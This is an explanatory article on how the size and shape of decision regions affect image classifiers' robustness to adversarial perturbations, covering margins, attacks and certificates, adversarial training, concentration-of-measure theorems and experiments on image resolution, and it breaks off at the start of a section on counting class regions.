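# How the size and shape of decision regions affect a classifier's robustness

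## Decision regions, margins and robustness

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". It therefore divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with a single label. An input is robust when small changes to it don't change its label, which is the case when it lies far from the edge of its region. Standard image classifiers have poor robustness. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), explains that for virtually any picture a network labels correctly, a search can find a change that moves the picture across the edge but is too faint for a person to notice. Because robustness depends on distance to an edge, researchers have tried to explain this weakness by the size and shape of the regions, and to fix it by changing them.

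### Regions and margins

A neural network that classifies images computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The decision region of a class is the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class. A region may consist of several separate pieces, and each connected piece is called a decision cell. The decision boundary is the surface where two classes tie for the highest logit.

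"Margin" can refer to two quantities. The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point of the decision boundary. The output margin is the gap between the score of the predicted class and the next highest score. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) stress in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that the network's scores give the output margin directly, but the input margin is the one that protects against changes to the input. For example, multiplying every logit by ten makes each output margin ten times larger but doesn't move the decision boundary, so the input margins stay the same.

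Two regions of the same size can also have very different input margins. No point on a strip of land 1,000 metres long and one metre wide is more than half a metre from the edge. A square with the same area has sides of about 32 metres, and its centre is almost 16 metres from the edge. A region's volume sets an upper limit on the margin of any point inside it, but how close points can get to that limit depends on the region's shape.

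In the 1990s Vladimir Vapnik and others developed maximum-margin classifiers, the best known of which is the support vector machine. Among all the boundaries that separate the training examples, these classifiers use the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The margin has an exact formula for these shallow models, and theorists expected a large margin to improve both accuracy on new data and resistance to perturbed inputs. Deep networks later achieved far better accuracy without any guarantee of a large margin. In 2013 *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, reported that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to images could make accurate networks misclassify them, which showed that a network can be highly accurate on test images even when its boundary lies very close to them.

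### Measuring distance on a small image

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. We measure distances on a scale where each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness) in 255 equal steps.

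The l2 norm of a change is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. If only one colour value in an image changes, from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1 and a viewer sees one odd dot. If all 3,072 values change by eight of the 255 brightness steps, the l-infinity norm is only 8/255, or about 0.03, but the many small changes add up to an l2 norm of about 1.74, which is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072.

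For any change to this image, the l2 norm is at least as large as the l-infinity norm and at most 55 times as large. The same bounds relate the image's l2 and l-infinity input margins, so a reader can learn very little from a margin quoted without its norm.

### A linear classifier by hand

For a linear classifier the geometry is simple enough to work out on paper. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and that each score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers plus a constant. The difference between the scores is then also a weighted sum:

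$$g(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Here the weight vector $w$ is the cat weights minus the dog weights. The classifier labels $x$ "cat" when $g(x)$ is positive, and the boundary is the flat surface where $g(x) = 0$. For a correctly labeled picture of a cat, the output margin is $g(x)$.

Add a change $r$ to the picture and the score difference becomes $g(x) + w \cdot r$. To reach the boundary, the term $w \cdot r$ has to cancel $g(x)$. Among all changes of a given length, the one that points straight against $w$ lowers the score the most, by its own length times the length of $w$. So the shortest change that reaches the boundary has length

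$$\frac{g(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2}$$

which is the output margin divided by the length of the weight vector. With more than two classes, one repeats the calculation for each rival class and keeps the smallest answer. For the l-infinity norm the best change moves every number by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the divisor becomes the sum of the absolute weights.

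For example, suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and a picture's output margin is 0.3. The weight vector has length 0.01 × 55.4 = 0.554, so the l2 input margin is 0.3 / 0.554, or about 0.54. The absolute weights add up to 30.72, so the l-infinity margin is 0.3 / 30.72, or about 0.0098, which is about two and a half brightness steps. Nobody would see a change this small, but it cancels the output margin because 3,072 negligible contributions all push the score the same way.

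With random noise, some contributions raise the score and others lower it, so most of the effect cancels. The squares of the 3,072 components of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, and no direction is special, so its squared component along $w$ averages 1/3,072 and a typical component is about 1/55. A random change must therefore be about 55 times longer than the most effective one to lower the score by the same amount. In the example, that means a length of about 30 instead of 0.54. A chosen change of two and a half steps is enough to make the classifier fail, whereas noise of length 30 shifts a typical colour value by more than half of its range, and the picture is hard to make out long before the label flips.

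The figure of 55 is a scale for the distance to the boundary, not an average. If we look both ways along each line, the boundary is more than 82 input margins away in half of all random directions, and within 28 in about one direction in twenty.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general result that covers attackers with only partial control. Suppose the input has $d$ dimensions and an attacker can change it only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. With high probability, the shortest successful change is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the input margin. The constants in the theorem allow a wide range for a single random direction, but they are close to 1 once $m$ reaches about 250. On the 3,072-dimensional image, letting the attacker choose freely within 31 random dimensions, one per cent of the total, cuts the factor from 55 for a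 single random direction to about 10.

Other work on linear classifiers found similar results under other definitions of noise. In one example with 2,500 dimensions, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reported that robustness to random noise was at least 15 times robustness to an adversarially chosen change. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, derived the square-root scaling for both kinds of noise, assuming the weight vector is also random.

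For deep networks, whose boundaries are curved, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues also requires that the boundary between two classes bend little over distances comparable to the input margin. Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four combinations of network and image collection, using 1,000 images for each estimate and subspaces that ranged from the whole space down to one hundredth of its dimensions. The ratio of measured to predicted distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 in every test. This is good evidence for the scaling but weaker evidence about the distances themselves, because they found both distances by an approximate search and checked the curvature condition mainly by drawing two-dimensional slices of the boundary.

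### Why the exact margin of a deep network is out of reach

Most of the networks in this literature consist of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which units are on (positive) and which are off (zero), the whole network is a linear function and the hand calculation above applies. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, each valid in its own patch of input space, and the nearest point of the boundary could lie in any of these patches.

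Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. Their algorithm delays deciding whether each unit is on or off, and splits the problem into those two cases only when necessary. They tested it on prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with 300 units each. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that checking a single input on a network of that size can take a few hours.

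Even an approximate answer is hard to compute. Weng and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly the natural logarithm of $n$ when one measures a change by the sum of its absolute values (the l1 norm), unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe.

These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used the fact that most units stay either on or off throughout a small neighbourhood of one image. In one network of 4,804 units, trained for robustness, only about 121 on average could still be either. This and other ways of reducing the computation let them evaluate a network of more than 100,000 units, though that network had been built to be robust and the images were small.

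An alternative that takes less computation is to treat the network as linear near the input. Elsayed and colleagues divide the output margin by the size of the gradient of the score difference, where the gradient is the list of rates at which the difference changes with each input number. For a linear classifier, this gives the exact distance to the boundary. For a deep network, it gives an estimate that can be too large or too small, so it doesn't prove anything about where the boundary lies.

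### Upper limits from attacks, lower limits from certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that alters the classifier's label, and an attack is a procedure that searches for one. If an attack finds a perturbation of length 0.5, the decision boundary is at most 0.5 from the input, so the perturbation's length is an upper bound on the input margin. A failed attack gives no bound on the margin, because the search may have missed a perturbation.

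*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) shows how much an upper limit on the margin can depend on the quality of the search. The shortest change that reaches a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle. An older attack, DeepFool, treats the network as linear at the current point, moves to where the boundary would then be and repeats, and it often reaches the boundary at a slant. The newer attack adds a step that pulls the change towards the perpendicular. On the same CIFAR-10 networks, this reduced the median l2 distance from 0.15 to 0.10, so a third of the margin measured with DeepFool was due to its weaker search.

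Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the changes an attack found with the smallest changes that would fool the network. They trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and attacked ten images with nine wrong target labels each. They then used Reluplex to shrink each change until no smaller one could exist. Where enough of these computations finished to judge, the attack's distances were on average within 12% of the minimum, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter. The attack uses gradient descent, which sometimes starts in the wrong direction and ends in a local minimum.

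A certificate is a proof that no change within some distance, the certified radius, alters the label. The certified radius is therefore a lower limit on the input margin. A typical method computes a set of scores that is sure to contain everything the network could output for inputs within the radius. If the predicted class has the highest score everywhere in that set, no change within the radius can alter the label. The set usually also contains scores that no input can produce, which makes the certified radius shorter than the true margin. On small networks, Weng and colleagues obtained radii a third to a half as long as the exact values, in less than a ten-thousandth of the time needed to compute those values.

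The same bracketing applies to a whole test set. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated size limit. For these inputs, the attack found no boundary within the limit, and a stronger attack can only lower the share. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact error under perturbation, which is one minus robust accuracy, for several MNIST networks. The rows below show four networks of one design, each trained to resist changes up to its own l-infinity limit. The certificates come from an earlier method by Kolter and Wong.

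| l-infinity limit | Error on unchanged images | Error found by attack | Exact error | Error not ruled out by certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At a limit of 0.1, the attack result is almost the same as the exact value. At 0.4, the attack fails to find a permitted change that would flip the classification for nearly 10% of images where one exists, and the certificate fails to prove that more than 13% of images are safe when they are. The attack was most likely to miss images whose true margin was just below the limit. For networks too large for exact methods, only the attack and certificate results are available, and the exact value lies between them.

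### Adversarial training and the problem of false robustness

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs perturbed to raise its loss (the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce). At each step, the developer runs an attack that perturbs the current training images within a size limit, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the perturbed images correctly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate that these repeated attacks can make training take up to fifty times as much computation as ordinary training. They also note that training against changes measured in one norm may not protect against changes measured in another. A network trained only against a weak, one-step attack can also remain vulnerable to stronger ones.

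Many other defences have looked effective and then failed, often because of gradient masking, in which a defence hinders the attacker's search but leaves the decision boundary close to the inputs. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to a few coarse levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to the input then usually has no effect on the score, so an attack that relies on the gradient fails, even if a slightly larger step in the right direction would change the label.

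The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence under test. The attacker might replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the slope, or write a new loss function that takes the defence into account. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) demonstrated the need for such tests by showing that seven defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, were vulnerable. An adaptive attack still gives only an upper limit on the input margin, but that limit is far more trustworthy than one from a standard attack that the defence has disabled.

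Adversarial training was one of the strongest defences in that round of tests, and it provably moved the boundary of a small network. Carlini and colleagues applied it to their MNIST network and computed the minimum distances again. In the 35 cases where the exact method finished both before and after, the average l-infinity distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn that result for those images, but it covers only a handful of digits and a network too small for anyone to deploy.

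## A theorem that small regions have nearby boundaries, and its test on real images

Adversarial training can push the boundary away from the inputs, but geometry may limit how far any method can push it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* that, for any classifier, if a decision region fills less than half of the space of images, almost all the points in it lie close to its boundary. Whether this explains why real classifiers are fragile depends on how real images are spread through that space. Experiments from 2026 estimated this spread and measured how much fragility changes with image size.

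### The theorem step by step

An image made of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 is a point in the unit cube $[0,1]^n$, which has volume 1 for every $n$. Each class of images has a probability density over the cube that is higher where images of that class are more common. Let $U$ be the density's highest value. The density averages 1 over the cube, so $U$ is at least 1. $U$ equals 1 only if the class covers the whole cube evenly, with random static as likely as any photograph.

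The proof applies to any class whose decision region fills at most half of the cube. At most one region can fill more than half, so the proof covers every class except possibly one.

1. The complement of the region, which is the set of all inputs with some other label, fills at least half of the cube.
2. Expand the complement by adding every point within l2 distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The expanded set contains every input that the classifier gives another label and every input that a change of length $\varepsilon$ can push across the boundary.
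3. An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower limit on the volume of the expanded set. The best-known inequality of this type is that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area, so it gains the least area when one adds a thin layer around it. For the cube, the slowest-growing shape depends on the volume and on $\varepsilon$, but Shafahi and colleagues adapted an inequality for Gaussian noise to show that every set filling at least half of the cube expands to a volume of at least $1 - e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$.
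4. The points left over are the safe ones, which have the right label and lie more than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. Their total volume is at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$.
5. The probability that an image of the class falls in a set is at most $U$ times the volume of the set.

Therefore, a random image of the class is either mislabelled or within $\varepsilon$ of another label with probability at least

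$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

(The published statement of the theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent, but this is a misprint, and the proof gives $\pi$.)

With $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound is 99.3% for any number of dimensions $n$, although typical distances in the cube grow with $n$. Two random points are typically about 23 apart when $n$ is 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and about 283 apart when $n$ is 480,000, as for a colour image of 400 by 400 pixels. A change of length 1 spread equally over all the numbers moves each by 4.6 brightness steps in the small image but by less than half a step in the large one.

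A simple classifier shows why the distance stays fixed. Suppose it labels an image "bright" if its numbers average more than one half, and "dark" otherwise. An image's distance to the boundary is then the gap between the sum of its numbers and $n/2$, divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For random images this gap has a typical size of $0.29\sqrt{n}$, so the typical distance is 0.29 for every $n$.

The case $U = 1$ is a little odd, because a class that covers the whole cube evenly has at least half of its images outside its own region, and the classifier mislabels all of those. A fairer case is a class that fills its own region evenly and nothing else, so that the classifier labels every image correctly. $U$ is then one divided by the region's volume. Shafahi and colleagues also give a sharper form of the bound that uses the region's actual volume, and from it one can calculate the share of such a class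 that must lie near the boundary:

| Region's share of the cube | Within 0.25 of the boundary | Within 0.5 | Within 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 47% | 79% | 98.8% |
| One tenth | 72% | 94% | 99.9% |
| One thousandth | 90% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

Smaller regions have nearer boundaries, but the effect is weak. If a class fills half of the cube, at least 90% of it is guaranteed to lie within 0.66 of the boundary. If it fills a thousandth of the cube, that distance is 0.25. Making the region 500 times smaller therefore reduces the guaranteed distance by a factor of less than three.

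Shafahi and colleagues obtained the same formula for the l-infinity norm, but it gives little information there, because no change can exceed 1 in this norm and only changes far below 1 are hard to see. They conclude that the formula cannot be improved much, because some sets expand almost as slowly as it allows. For instance, if a classifier splits the cube in half by whether one colour value of one pixel is above one half, an attacker must change that value by 64 brightness steps on average.

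For sparse changes, which alter a few of the numbers by any amount, the bound is $1 - 2U e^{-k^2/n}$, where $k$ is how many numbers the attacker may alter. With $U = 1$, altering 128 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image is enough for 99% of the class.

### Concentration of measure

The theorem relies on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all points lie close to any set of substantial volume. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses it to prove a similar result for a wide family of spaces. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of inputs. Concentration implies that at least half of all inputs lie close to this error region, and applying it a second time shows that most inputs do. A small change can therefore turn almost any correctly labelled input into a mislabelled one.

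Mahloujifar and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest error, so their theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues also covers a perfect classifier, because it uses the distance to another label.

Two other results from 2018 use the same reasoning in special settings. Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial task with two classes of points on two concentric spheres. They showed that a classifier with even a small error rate has errors close to most points. Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi studied images that a smooth function generates from Gaussian noise and found that every classifier of such images has adversarial examples.

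Human vision seems to conflict with these results. People sometimes misread a badly written 5 as a 6, but small changes to an image rarely fool them. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) take this as a sign that the theorems are too general to describe natural images.

### How real images can escape the bound

The bound depends on $U$, which can be enormous. If every number in the images of some class stays within half of its range, for example between 0.25 and 0.75, then in 3,072 dimensions the class occupies $2^{-3072}$ of the cube, or about one part in $10^{925}$, and $U$ is at least $10^{925}$. The factor $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$ offsets this only when $\varepsilon$ reaches about 26, and no two images in such a class can be more than 28 apart. At any distance of practical interest, the bound is below zero and gives no information.

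Shafahi and colleagues examined this possibility with enlarged copies of the MNIST digits. They replaced each pixel with a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels, which raises the dimension without adding any information, and proved that the best possible robustness hardly changes. If every classifier of the small digits is vulnerable to changes of length $\varepsilon$ on a given share of images, every classifier of the large digits is vulnerable to changes of length $b\varepsilon$ on at least the same share, and the converse also holds. This is because shrinking or enlarging the images first turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other. The enlarged images are also $b$ times longer as vectors, so the change per pixel stays the same. In the bound, $U$ grows exactly fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

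In experiments on images of digits 28, 56 and 112 pixels a side, ordinary networks became much more fragile as the images grew. But with adversarial training, the distance needed to fool the network doubled each time the side doubled, as the proof predicts. The extra fragility of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits at 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggest that varied photographs spread over more of the cube than digits do, which lowers $U$, and that this complexity matters more than dimension. The comparison fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows $U$ for either collection and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

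They also discuss other ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. A classifier that may answer "don't know" could give real labels to only a tiny part of the cube, but an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region. If the images of a class lie on a surface with no volume, $U$ is infinite. Adding a little random noise thickens the surface so that the theorem can be applied to the thickened class, although its $U$ may still be very large.

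### Robustness requires a localised class

Pal and colleagues proved that this is the only escape, because a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has its probability packed into a tiny volume. They call such a class "concentrated", but this is easily confused with concentration of measure, which has the opposite effect on robustness. Later work uses "localised" instead. A distribution is localised if a set $S$ holds nearly all of its probability and has volume at most $Ce^{-an}$, where $C$ and $a$ are positive constants. This bound shrinks exponentially with the dimension $n$.

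The proof bounds the volume of a region's deep interior, meaning the points more than $\varepsilon$ from its boundary. Pal and colleagues scale the inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality then implies that the deep interior has at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of the region's volume. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $n = 3{,}072$, this is about one part in $10^{141}$. (If one shrinks the CIFAR-10 cube to fit inside the ball, 0.1 corresponds to a distance of about 2.8 on the usual scale.) A classifier is robust at this distance only on images in the deep interior. If it is robust on 95% of a class, 95% of the class must lie in that fraction of the region's volume. When the classes are equally common, a similar statement holds for all of them.

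Localisation doesn't guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the sets of different classes to lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, except for a small share of the probability. Expanding each set by $\varepsilon$ and giving the expanded set the label of its class then produces a robust classifier.

Their example uses a sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues had proved a similar theorem. One class is concentrated around a single point, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The first class has infinite peak density, so the theorem gives no information about it. A single flat cut separates the two classes, and half of the first class lies more than 0.05 from that cut in any number of dimensions. The result shows that robust classifiers can exist but gives no general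 method for finding them.

### Testing the theorem's assumption on real images

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out to measure how localised real images are and how fragility changes with resolution. They used three collections:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes.
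- ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators produced each one.

In each collection, they shrank large images to several sizes, so the content stayed the same while the dimension changed. Unlike enlarged digits, the larger versions contain real extra detail.

To estimate the volume of a class, they fitted a box around its images, turned to line up with the directions in which the images vary most. They then computed

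$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{n}$$

so that the volume is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The average side of the box, taken as a geometric mean, is $e^{-\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ stays above a positive constant as $n$ grows, the class is localised.

| Collection | Average class, 32 pixels | Average class, 96 pixels | All classes together, 32 pixels | All classes together, 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
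| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the average side fell from 0.45 of the brightness range at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 by 96. Every class in every collection was localised by this measure, and more so at higher resolution.

These values of $\lambda$ make the theorem useless for real images. If the class fills its box evenly, the bound is positive only when the mean squared error of the change, $\varepsilon^2/n$, exceeds roughly $\lambda/\pi$. For $\lambda = 0.80$, this threshold is about 0.25, which corresponds to changing a typical number by half its range. The changes that fool the networks have mean squared errors of around $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$, or less.

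The exact values of $\lambda$ are less certain than the fact that they are large. A box in $n$ dimensions has zero volume unless it contains more than $n$ images, and $n$ is 27,648 for images of 96 by 96 pixels. A VegSeed class has only 300 photographs, so Goradel and colleagues made about 100 altered versions of each by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. This gave them at least 30,000 images per class. They describe this as a numerical device and don't claim that it reproduces the true distribution.

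The 300 originals spread out in at most 299 directions, so the alterations determine the box's width in nearly all the other directions. At 96 pixels, the images barely outnumber the dimensions, which makes the box look thinner than it would with more images and probably exaggerates the rise in $\lambda$. A box is also usually larger than the smallest set that would hold the class, which causes an opposite error.

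The last two columns of the table matter for robustness because they show that most of the localisation is common to all the classes in a collection. In Food-30 at 96 pixels, the box around all 30 classes has a $\lambda$ of 1.86, compared with 2.27 for an average class. Much of the effect therefore comes from features that all photographs share, such as neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and doesn't show that the classes lie far apart. Goradel and colleagues considered the separation between classes too hard to measure and turned to experiments on trained networks.

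### What happens to 192 networks as resolution rises

Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four training methods, four image resolutions and three image collections. The designs were MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a classifier built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model. They trained each network normally, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, or with a denoising step before classification. The images were 64, 128, 256 or 400 pixels a side, so they had between 12,288 and 480,000 dimensions.

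They attacked each network by following the gradient in small steps until the label changed. For each network, they then reported the mean squared error that was enough to fool it on 90% of the test images it had originally labelled correctly. The results for Food-30, in millionths, include these eight designs:

| Network | Training | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
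| MobileNet | Normal | 12.5 | 3.01 | 0.945 | 0.449 | 28-fold |
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 13.5 | 4.86 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 7.8-fold |
| EfficientNet | Normal | 11.5 | 4.08 | 1.07 | 0.845 | 14-fold |
| CLIP | Normal | 3.99 | 2.01 | 1.11 | 0.612 | 6.5-fold |
| MobileNet | Adversarial | 47.1 | 17.6 | 9.17 | 3.33 | 14-fold |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 5.6-fold |
| EfficientNet | Adversarial | 39.0 | 17.4 | 4.04 | 2.89 | 13-fold |
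| CLIP | Adversarial | 6.58 | 4.49 | 2.30 | 1.33 | 4.9-fold |

Every network became easier to fool at each increase in resolution, and so did the eight with JPEG compression or denoising. For the normally trained MobileNet at 400 pixels, the attacker's change averages about a sixth of a brightness step per pixel value. An ordinary image file can't record a change that small unless the attacker concentrates it in a few pixels.

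Goradel and colleagues summarise each collection by its most robust network at each resolution. For these networks, the error fell about 6-fold for Food-30, 15-fold for VegSeed and over 20-fold for ResynthDB. The most robust network was usually adversarially trained, but its design changed with resolution for VegSeed and ResynthDB, so those two figures compare different designs. The networks for larger images were generally more accurate on unchanged images, so they could still be more accurate under very small attacks.

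### Error per pixel and distance give different pictures

A falling mean squared error doesn't mean that the boundary is getting closer in l2 distance. The l2 distance is the square root of the mean squared error times $n$, and $n$ grows 39-fold between 64 and 400 pixels. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30, the error falls from 316 to 56.8 millionths, but the distance rises:

| | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 |
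|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 distance that fools 90% of images | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |

If $U$ stayed the same at every resolution, the cube theorem would guarantee a boundary within a fixed distance. A network whose distance stayed constant would show a 39-fold fall in error per pixel. If larger images added no new detail, like Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged digits, the best possible error per pixel would stay constant and the distance would grow about sixfold, from 2.0 to 12.3. The measured distance grew 2.6-fold, which fits neither case.

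Results differ for other networks. On Food-30, the distance for the normally trained MobileNet rose only from 0.39 to 0.46, close to the constant-distance pattern. On ResynthDB, the error for the adversarially trained MobileNet fell about 340-fold, so even the distance shrank, from 0.93 to 0.32. Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution has a stronger effect when a task depends on weak cues, as telling image generators apart probably does.

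Changing an image's resolution changes more than its dimension. The CLIP model accepts only one image size, so the system first resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. The network therefore receives the same number of values at every resolution, yet its error on Food-30 fell 6.5-fold as resolution increased. The extra detail in the larger pictures or the resizing itself may account for some of the fall.

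Training may also have affected the results. Goradel and colleagues used the same attack settings for adversarial training at all resolutions, and each VegSeed class had only about 240 training photographs. A better-trained network might lose less robustness as images grow, just as the adversarially trained networks lost less on enlarged digits. All the distances are upper limits from a single kind of attack. The distances for networks with JPEG compression or denoising are the least reliable, because this pre-processing can cause gradient masking.

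The experiments thus support the practical claim that, at higher resolution, smaller changes per pixel are enough to change how networks trained in the usual ways classify an image. They don't support the cube theorem as the explanation, because its main assumption fails on the same images. Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks themselves.

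### Reaching a chosen label

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, such as "pizza". The target region may be much smaller than half of the cube, so the original theorem doesn't apply directly. Goradel and colleagues extended it by expanding the target region in two stages.

Let the target region have volume $V$. The first stage expands it by

$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V)}{\pi}}$$

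which is enough for the expanded region to fill about half of the cube. If it filled less than half, the rest of the cube would be a set of more than half. Almost all points would then lie within $\varepsilon_0$ of that set, and the points left out would have a total volume below $V$. But the whole target region lies farther away than that and has volume $V$, which is a contradiction. The second stage expands the half-cube by a further $\varepsilon$, as in the original proof, and leaves out a volume of at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$. So with probability at least $1 - Ue^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$, an image lies within $\varepsilon + \varepsilon_0$ of the target region.

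The extra distance $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.86 if the target region fills a tenth of the cube, 1.48 if it fills a thousandth, and only 2.1 if it fills a millionth. The region's size has little effect because $\varepsilon_0$ depends on it only through the square root of a logarithm. At a fixed error per pixel, $\varepsilon$ grows with the square root of the dimension while $\varepsilon_0$ stays the same, so the extra distance needed to reach a chosen label tends to zero relative to $\varepsilon$.

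This result shares the original theorem's weakness of needing a moderate $U$. It also assumes that no region's volume shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. Goradel and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because the regions of a classifier with $m$ classes have an average volume of $1/m$, but they didn't measure the volumes.

Goradel and colleagues measured how much targeted attacks must change an image, using the most robust network at each resolution. On Food-30, the mean squared error needed for 90% success, averaged over target classes, was 3.6 times the untargeted figure at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. On VegSeed the ratio fell from 3.8 to about 2.2. On ResynthDB it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels but rose to 3.9 at 400, where they suspect numerical noise because the changes are so small. For the hardest target class in each collection, the ratio was between 3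 and 6.5.

Converting these errors to l2 distances again gives a different result. On Food-30, the extra distance needed to reach a chosen label rose from 1.7 at 64 pixels to 3.2 at 400 pixels, and the ratio fell only because the untargeted distance grew faster. On VegSeed, the extra distance fell from 2.7 to 2.3. The theorem's constant $\varepsilon_0$ doesn't predict either trend, although the extra distances are modest, as it suggests they should be. Goradel and colleagues also tested every pair of starting class and target class, and found none for which the attack was practically impossible.

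## Counting the class regions around a single image

Because no pair of classes resisted targeted attacks, regions of every class seem to lie within reach of every image. *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) estimates that $10^{100}$ or more such regions surround a single image, but this estimate depends on a simple model that can be wrong by an enormous factor.

### One change for many images

Fort looked for a single change $P$ that makes a classifier give each of $n$ different images its own target label. For example, adding $P$ to a picture of a cat might give "tree", while adding the same $P$ to a picture of a tortoise gives "plane". He picked the target labels at random and used a standard gradient search to reduce the average loss over the $n$ images.

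Fort's main network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. He took the images from CIFAR-10 and enlarged them to 224 by 224 pixels. The search gave every image its chosen label in batches of up to about 160 images. Larger batches produced more successes in total but also some failures, and Fort suspects the search dealt with the easiest images first.

At higher resolution, the search could change more images together, using changes with a smaller l-infinity norm. These changes were still well above 8/255, the usual limit in tests of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The counted regions therefore lie in a wider neighbourhood than those tests examine.

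The predicted class was as easy to change for images of pure noise as for photographs. Fort also trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the logits of several at a time. As he averaged more networks, a single perturbation could change the predicted class of fewer images.

In another comparison, Fort trained one ResNet-50 on the true CIFAR-10 labels and another on the same images with the labels shuffled. He attacked 128 images at once. The network trained on shuffled labels was easier to fool with a change of a given size, and more of its images could be changed together. One plausible reason is that memorising random labels requires a network to put boundaries between similar images, but Fort didn't test this.

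### From the number of images to the number of regions

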